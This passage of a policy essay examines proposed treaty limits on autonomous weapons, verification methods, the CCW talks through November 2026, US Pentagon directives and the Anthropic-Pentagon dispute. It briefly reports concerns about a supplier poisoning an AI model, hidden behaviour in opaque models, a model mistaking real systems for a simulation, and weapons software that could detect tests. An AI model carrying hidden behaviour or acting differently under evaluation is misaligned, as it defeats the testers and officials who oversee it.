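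Nobody can derive a one-hour limit on searching by interpreting the word "feasible", though, so if armies need numerical limits, states will have to agree on them. States would also have to agree on a ban on targeting people, since soldiers are normally lawful targets. The ICRC says its additions go beyond existing law. When Russia answers that existing law suffices, it must mean that the extra protection isn't worth having, and that claim depends on the other two premises.

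### Whether rules would change what armies do

The ICRC argues that clear rules would help manufacturers avoid costly redesigns and legal risks. A company would probably develop software that finds tanks rather than software that finds people if most of its customers had renounced software that finds people. This would also affect the armies of countries that never signed, since many of them buy foreign drones and components. The effect would be much stronger if the treaty also covered manufacture and transfer, which the group's text no longer does.

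A treaty will not stop a ruler who wants to massacre a minority, and armies already break the laws of war without autonomous weapons. Rules matter more for the officers, lawyers and engineers of governments that usually try to comply. For them, a limit such as "no more than one hour" is easier to follow, and harder to argue away under pressure, than a duty to take feasible precautions.

The harder problem is that rivals might cheat. In a long war, the advantage from cheating would probably be short. An army that obeyed the rules would still have drones with cameras and recognition software, so it could probably copy the cheater within weeks, though its version would be poorly tested at first. By contrast, a country that has given up nuclear weapons needs years to build them again.

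A surprise attack is different, because the attacker may need an advantage for only one day. If someone has hidden 100,000 small drones near a city, being able to retaliate in kind three weeks later does little to protect it. A rule about use gives no warning of such an attack. Limits on stockpiles might, if anyone could check them, but the group deleted its only provision on stockpiles.

### The military cost

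Defence against missiles and drone swarms is the best argument for letting machines fire by themselves. Suppose 500 attack drones approach a port at 150 kilometres an hour, and the defenders' guns have a range of 5 kilometres. The drones cross that distance in two minutes. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can handle twelve drones in that time, so the port would need 42 operators, all alert at the right moment and no two choosing the same drone.

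That is a good reason not to require human approval everywhere, but it isn't a reason to reject the two-tier proposal. Incoming drones and missiles are military by nature and have nobody aboard, so neither of the ICRC's additions would protect them. A limit on duration would be more of a problem, because an air defence battery may have to stay ready for weeks. States could exempt defences against uncrewed munitions from that limit, provided they kept the surrounding airspace clear. Missile defences can also kill pilots, as Patriot batteries did in 2003.

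Ukraine is a harder case. It is defending itself against Russia, which has a larger army and opposes new rules, and jamming regularly cuts Ukrainian pilots off from their drones. If a ban left those drones useless, more Ukrainians would die.

Much of the technology that works despite jamming would remain legal. Pixel lock, which steers a drone to a target its pilot has marked, falls outside paragraph 25. Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which no jammer can block. The pilot keeps control throughout the flight, but the spool is heavy and the fibre can snag or break. A drone that finds tanks or air defence radars by itself would also remain legal, within limits.

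The ICRC's additions would still weaken Ukraine's defence. Russian soldiers often advance on foot, or in ordinary cars and on motorbikes. Under the additions, an autonomous drone could not target the soldiers at all, or the vehicles, which are military targets only because soldiers use them. Where jamming is heavy and the target is too far away for a drone controlled through fibre-optic cable, Ukraine might have to let some attackers through. Supporters of the additions can reply that software is least reliable against these targets, but an army about to lose a trench may prefer unreliable drones to none.

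Ukraine's delegation nonetheless supported most of the draft text in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, it called the requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want both. It also wanted a firm duty to reduce bias. That draft did not contain the ICRC's additions, so Ukraine's support shows only that a state fighting for survival can accept rules about testing and quality. Whether it could accept a ban on targeting people probably depends on whether Russia would observe one too.

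### Why a software change can remove the human

A typical drone with a human in the loop might work as follows:

1. The camera sends pictures to recognition software.
2. The software draws a box around each object that matches the target profile.
3. The operator sees the box, and the drone waits for a yes or a no.
4. After a yes, the guidance software steers the drone into the target.

A programmer can remove the operator by changing the third step so that the drone attacks whenever the match is close enough. The camera, radio, warhead and recognition software stay the same. The change might take a few lines of code or a single setting, and an army could send it to a thousand drones overnight and reverse it before an inspector arrived. Armies can already use Anduril's Altius with or without an operator at this step.

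Inspectors can test samples for banned chemicals, and satellites can photograph missile silos, but no comparable method can show whether a drone needs human permission to attack. Networked weapons are even harder to verify because, as Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!, the combination of parts that makes up the weapon can change between attacks. An inspector could find on Monday that a launcher fires only on an officer's order, and on Tuesday the army could connect it to software that gives the order instead.

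### What logs, inspections and tests could show

Investigators would have a better chance of establishing what happened in a particular attack. The control station could record the picture the operator saw, who approved the strike and when, and when the weapon lost its link. To stop the army from rewriting the record, software could compute a digital fingerprint for each entry from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing one entry would change every later fingerprint. Each day, the army would deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body, without revealing anything about its operations. After a disputed strike, it would hand over the relevant entries, and investigators would check them against the deposit. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records of this kind in 2013.

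Investigators could learn from such a log that one officer approved 300 strikes in an hour, an average of one every twelve seconds. They could also learn that a drone lost its link and, twenty minutes later, hit a vehicle that nobody had marked. But the log would not show whether the officer was thinking about each strike, or whether a script was entering the approvals under her name. An army could also leave an embarrassing strike out of the log, so investigators would need wreckage, video or witnesses to know that an entry was missing.

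States have not agreed to anything like this. The group dropped traceability from its text after Britain suggested mentioning only explainability. Türkiye recorded that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The fingerprint scheme would not need either, but investigators trying to learn why software picked a particular target probably would.

Inspectors could also examine a sample of drones. If a share p of the drones carry forbidden software, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

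P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the drones carry forbidden software, a sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, but if only 1% carry it, the chance falls to 45%. These figures hold only if inspectors can recognise the software and nobody has replaced it before the inspection. Surprise visits would make replacement harder, but few armies would let foreigners copy the software from their newest drones at an hour's notice.

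In wartime, the enemy can do some of the inspection by examining the weapons it recovers. Ukraine publishes lists of the components it finds in Russian drones. A powerful processor shows that a drone could run recognition software, and an intact memory chip might show what software it did run. This evidence is valuable because the drones' owner didn't choose which ones were examined, though outsiders would have reason to distrust an enemy's account of it.

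Tests can more easily show that a weapon has an ability than that it lacks one. If a drone attacks a dummy tank on a test range with its radio off and no target marked, it can plainly select targets. If it does nothing, its software may have recognised the test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Tests are more useful for a government that wants to know whether its own weapons are predictable, provided the conditions are realistic. TNO's detector performed very well until someone put branches on the vehicles. Ukraine told the group that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while Britain wanted them only "when necessary", because other evidence may sometimes be enough. An update can also make old test results useless, which matters a great deal for weapons whose software may change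 every few weeks. The December draft called for a new review after any modification with a significant effect on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Britain preferred "material" to "significant", as it is more familiar to the lawyers who do such reviews. After the September session, France listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects missing from the report.

Inspectors can check limits on visible features without examining the software. During the Cold War, the United States fitted the B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles with rounded panels where the wings met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could count them. For drones, inspectors could measure the battery or fuel tank, since a quadcopter that can fly for only 25 minutes can't search a town for six hours, whatever its software does. They could also check the size and type of warhead, or count the drones in a depot.

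A physical lock might go further. Some nuclear weapons will not arm without a code, and a drone's warhead could likewise have a separate circuit that needs a fresh code for each strike. Inspectors could examine that circuit without seeing any targeting software. But the army would have to either send the code by radio, which jamming would block, or load it before launch, which would allow one attack without showing who had chosen the target.

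These methods work much better for limits on time, weapon size and the number of strikes than for a ban on a capability. They might show that an army broke the rules in a particular attack, but they could not assure its enemy that the army was unable to break them.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The ICRC's favourite precedent is the CCW's fourth protocol, which bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. States adopted it in 1995, when a Chinese company was already marketing a portable blinding laser. The United States, Russia and China joined later, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

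The CCW protocol on blinding lasers supports parts of the case for a treaty. It shows that states can agree by consensus to ban a weapon before it becomes common, and that the ban can hold without inspectors, since the protocol has none. It also shows that states can prohibit one use of a technology and keep others, because armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could likewise exempt missile defences.

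Armies gave up very little under the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier and a laser that blinded him was rarely the best one. Autonomy is useful in the air, at sea and on land, most of all where jamming is heavy. Blinding lasers were also rare in 1995, while drones that select their own targets seem to be spreading already. And the protocol defines the banned lasers by what they were designed to do, a test that fits a purpose-built weapon much better than a drone whose function an army can change with a software update. The protocol is fairly good evidence that a narrow ban is possible, but weak evidence that armies would accept broad limits on weapons they want.

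### The landmine treaty and the states that left it

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a closer comparison, because armies valued those mines and had millions of them. It bans making, stockpiling, transferring and using them, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, so a treaty can change the behaviour of many armies even if the most powerful ones stay out.

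The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people uses the central part of the landmine treaty's definition, which covers mines that explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty already applies that definition to a weapon that can work with or without a human. The Claymore, an American mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier sets it off by remote control and unlawful if he attaches a tripwire. Members may keep their Claymores, and everyone else relies largely on their promise not to add tripwires. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate and depends on members' annual reports, a procedure for clarifying doubts and the work of campaigners. States have lived with that uncertainty for a quarter of a century, but an army would have to fit tripwires one at a time, whereas it can update a whole fleet of drones at once.

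The Mine Ban Treaty has recently lost members. Withdrawals by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, followed by Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia and wanted the option of using mines to defend themselves against it. The treaty still has more than 150 members, but it has lost support among those that most expect to need mines.

These withdrawals show that states may abandon a ban once an invasion seems likely and their probable enemy isn't bound by it. They don't prove that rivals cheat, as is often claimed, because Russia had never joined the treaty. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that didn't include Russia would face the same pressure sooner, because the war that makes the weapons attractive is already under way.

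A treaty can limit when its members may leave. Withdrawal from the landmine treaty takes six months and doesn't take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several members objected that the treaty doesn't allow this. The CCW has a similar rule with a one-year notice period, so a state that joined a protocol on autonomous weapons could not lawfully leave during a war. That would reassure its neighbours, but it would also give a government that fears an invasion a good reason not to join.

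## The campaign and the negotiations from 2012 to 2026

The campaign for a treaty began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report urging states to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The next month Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked governments to halt work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

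In November 2013 the CCW's members asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

AI researchers joined the campaign in July 2015 with an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. Thousands of them eventually signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and other famous outsiders. The signatories called for a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which left room for missile defences. They also worried that autonomous weapons would turn the public against AI in general. In 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies sent the CCW a similar warning. The signatories of both letters knew what the technology could do, though few were experts on war.

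The Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and by 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use, but they neither define these weapons nor ban them.

The next attempt achieved little. When the group finished a year of talks in December 2021, Switzerland, speaking also for Norway, South Africa, Sweden and others, told the Sixth Review Conference that the result "disappointed us deeply". In the joint statement, published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021), these countries said the group had made real progress that year but then failed to capitalise on it. The conference told the group to continue and to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a document from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2022).

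### How one state can block a decision

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a decision passes if no member formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. But a single objection blocks a decision, even if the other 127 members support it.

Members need consensus at every stage, from adopting an agenda and giving the experts a mandate to approving their report and adopting a protocol. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore object to a single verb in the mandate, which attracts much less attention than rejecting a finished treaty years later.

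Consensus also makes the bargaining lopsided, because the majority needs the objector's agreement while the objector is usually content with no decision. As a result, the majority makes most of the concessions.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state doesn't need this veto to avoid unwanted obligations. The veto lets it stop other states from making a rule in the CCW's name. Such a rule would put pressure on states that hadn't accepted it and might discourage companies from selling them the weapons.

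The best argument for the rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. The United States, Russia, China and India all belong to the CCW, and none of them has joined the landmine treaty, which other states negotiated outside the CCW. The drawback is that the CCW produces very little. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had not passed any new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Members did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it mostly concerns clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.

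### What the General Assembly votes measure

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they aren't binding. Austria has led resolutions on autonomous weapons there since 2023. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
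| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in favour on 29 October 2026. The full Assembly votes again later in the year, and its totals differ slightly because different delegations attend. In December 2023, it adopted the first resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

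The governments in these large majorities committed themselves to very little by voting yes. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one arranged informal consultations in New York. The United States voted for both, though even then it did not favour a treaty. The votes show that nearly every government wants the subject discussed, but they are much weaker evidence of how many would accept limits on their own weapons.

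### A deadline without a mandate

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to conclude negotiations on a treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

The CCW's members met a month later and gave the group of experts a different task. The group was to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording meant that the elements might end up in a treaty or a political declaration, or might not be used at all. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year to write them.

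Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Negotiations had not yet begun, and four months remained to conclude them.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September. They recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

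### The positions before the conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty soonest. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). On 22 October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites The Guardian.

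The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, offered a slower version. His draft gave negotiators 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, the same total as the experts had had over the previous three years.

Russia was the firmest opponent. It argued that existing law is enough. According to the United Nations transcript, it said in September that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions" and that taking the subject to any other body would be counterproductive. Together these positions would keep the talks in the only place where Russia can veto the result.

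The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. In September it was fairly constructive about process, asking for a mandate lasting several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. These are reasonable requests from a government that wants workable rules, but they would also suit one that wants to delay them. The American vote against the 2025 resolution makes delay a more plausible motive than it used to be.

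**Israel** joined Russia and the United States in opposing a timetable for a binding instrument, in keeping with its objections to the experts' draft.

**China** is harder to classify. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. It abstained in the General Assembly in 2023. Since 2018 it has said it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would restrict it very little. Its definition of an unacceptable weapon includes the condition that nobody can switch it off once it has started, and hardly any army would want such a weapon.

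**India** voted against the 2023 resolution but not against the next two. It wants the experts to have enough time to "continue deliberations", and it would like states to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, and one of them, Pakistan, was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013.

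**Ukraine** has the strongest reason to want these weapons, because it is fighting Russia's invasion and needs drones that work despite jamming. It has still been more open to rules than Russia, since it abstained on the 2024 resolution and supported most of the experts' draft in September 2026.

### What the campaign's count of 98 states includes

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. That test is looser than the title suggests, because it counts a government that would merely go along with negotiations the same as Austria, which has pushed for them for years.

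Other counts, based on stricter criteria, were lower. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and a year later more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions. Fifty states made the October call for a strict mandate, but only about a dozen backed the one-year deadline.

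If all 98 states in the loosest count belong to the CCW, they make up 77% of its members, more than enough to win a two-thirds vote. But under the consensus rule, they needed the other 30 not to object.

### The conference of 16 to 21 November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on a Monday. The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. The decisive sessions were closed, so parts of his account rely on what delegates told him. The table shows how the mandate shrank.

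| When | Main wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | Every operative part was in square brackets, meaning disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
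| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | No commitment to a protocol |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | No commitment to any binding elements |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiating, prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. It lasted a few hours.

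The 2 a.m. text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected that this was a tactic, but the majority could not dispute it at that hour, whether or not it was true. The conference adopted the weaker version shortly before 5 a.m.

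Løvold and Jurist both blame the United States as well as Russia. Løvold's account supports this for the earlier days, when both governments gradually weakened the text, but he describes only Russian objections in the last few hours. The United States might have accepted the 2 a.m. wording or might have let Russia do the objecting, and it is hard to tell which because the talks were closed.

### What the new mandate commits states to

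The Group of Governmental Experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist and 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) both report that the experts will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a choice the mandate leaves open. The CCW's members must then agree. Both steps need consensus, so a state that opposes a treaty will have at least two more chances to block one.

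Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. His foreign ministry also described the decision as the start of a path towards an international agreement, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

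The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to discuss the issue "for the 14th year".

The wording of the group's mandates gives some support to both readings. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now it is to elaborate "an instrument". Thöni can fairly say that the task has grown from ideas to parts of a text to a whole text. The campaigners can reply that "elaborate" was already the verb in 2021, and that after five years of work the mandate still does not say "negotiate".

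I doubt that the verb matters as much as both sides claimed. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. But that mandate named a convention from the start, and the negotiators could vote if they couldn't reach consensus. The experts on autonomous weapons have neither advantage, so the loss of "protocol" probably did more damage than the loss of "negotiate".

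### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to go elsewhere. They have several ways to do so.

In September, Panama suggested exploring a route that stays partly inside the convention, the CCW's Article 8, according to the United Nations transcript. Under that article, any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference on it if a majority of members agree. A majority is 65 of the 128 members, well below the campaign's count of 98. But the conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Article 8 could therefore get round a veto on starting negotiations but probably not a veto on the result.

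A second route is for willing governments to negotiate by themselves. Canada did this for landmines after a disappointing CCW conference in 1996, and Norway did it for cluster munitions after another in 2006. Each process produced a treaty in about 15 months, but the largest military powers stayed out of both.

The third is the General Assembly, where the Arms Trade Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the Assembly voted 113 to 35 in December 2016 to negotiate, is less encouraging because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

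Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could probably win such a vote. Important Assembly decisions need the support of two-thirds of the states voting yes or no, so 98 votes in favour would be enough unless 50 or more states voted against. No more than five states voted against any of the resolutions from 2023 to 2025.

But some of the 98 might not follow if the talks leave the CCW. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate in November, yet in September it had cautioned against moving the talks, because splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. South Korea gave a similar warning and wanted all the major states involved. India opposes any parallel set of rules. A state can want a treaty and still think that one without Russia, the United States and Israel would leave out too many important armies.

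Supporters don't have to choose yet, since they could attend the expert group in 2027 and 2028 while preparing a vote in New York. The prospect of a treaty written without them might make the objectors more flexible in Geneva, or give them an excuse to stop cooperating there. Panama already seems to have lost patience. It doubted that repeating the same discussions was worth the cost, and proposed that the experts meet for no more than five days if they received a mandate like the last one.

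## American policy and the dispute over company limits

While the Geneva talks continue, each government sets its own rules for autonomous weapons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It explains how to get autonomous weapons approved. It does not ban them or require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision as a Pentagon official, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Lawfare calls the belief in a ban a "widespread misperception", even inside the Defense Department. In 2026 a Pentagon official still claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

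### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself. Under the DoD directive, the drone would go through these steps:

1. Engineers design it to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials review the design: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check how the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, what tests the developers plan, and a preliminary legal review.
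3. Testers try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts.
4. Before the Army can field the drone, there is a second senior review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check the test results, the operators' training, a full legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unexpected behaviour.
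5. If the Army later changes the algorithms, the targets or the place of use so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the drone, it needs both reviews again.

A weapon with an autonomous mode needs these reviews even if its crews normally approve each strike. The rule is sensible because an army can easily switch modes.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgment.

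The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate rules on testing and judgment, so those presumably still apply.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. The directive also sets no numerical standard for reliability. Developers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so the result depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are.

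### New orders in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a strategy memo on AI. The administration now calls his department the Department of War. He gave officials 180 days to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, quotes his argument that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

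Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* probably overstates the memo's effect when it says the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The article quotes no passage that repeals the requirement, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, still treated it as part of the directive that summer. But officials under orders to move faster may apply a vague requirement less strictly, even if its wording stays the same.

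The directive's wording may change too. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite it. According to a passage quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that shorter testing or weaker human judgment could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in allied countries. The Patriot shootings of 2003 show that friendly fire is a realistic concern. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

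The revision was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline or what a new version would change.

### The Senate bill and the new command

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but only Congress can change a statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the two reviews and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Liang reports that the bill would also require the following:

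- a person able to supervise the weapon and to stop it, with a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central record of failures and near misses
- a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The record-keeping rule resembles the traceability requirement that the UN group dropped in September. The supervision rule, read literally, is stricter than the current directive, which allows unsupervised autonomous weapons. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like.

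The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee does not oppose these weapons. A shorter House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and leave it more discretion. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress. Even if they pass, someone has to do the testing, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of its testing office, DOT&E, by two-thirds.

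Hegseth is also reorganising the forces that would use the weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the planners' memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

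A single headquarters could help the services share test results and fix faults faster. It could also put a very large drone force under one officer, which people who fear a coup with drones want to avoid. The risk depends on whether the command only builds and trains the force or also directs it in battle. The similar command proposed in the Senate draft would operate its drones through the existing regional and other commands, keeping several commanders involved.

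### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

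In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The change would have mattered because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the directive is only internal policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The company argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said this judgment came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

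Anthropic's claim about reliability is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because it relies on the company's own training and testing. The poor results on camouflaged vehicles came from an image detector, which is a different kind of software from Anthropic's models. The security incidents of 2026 are more relevant, because a model that can mistake real computer systems for a simulation seems unsuited to deciding whom to attack.

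Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later raised a more practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer in the middle of an attack might not have time to make that call.

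Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

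### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | Against Anthropic, 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The government punished the company for its speech | The Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk |
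| Next step | Government expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and denied it a chance to respond before penalising it. She also held that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

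The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. It backed away from this claim once it was clear that the company has no access to a model after delivery, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before using it. At a hearing in July, government lawyers answered that such models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware, according to *Judge*, an Associated Press story by Huamani (2026). This objection has some merit, since hidden behaviour in a model can be very hard to find. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind.

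Lin did not decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

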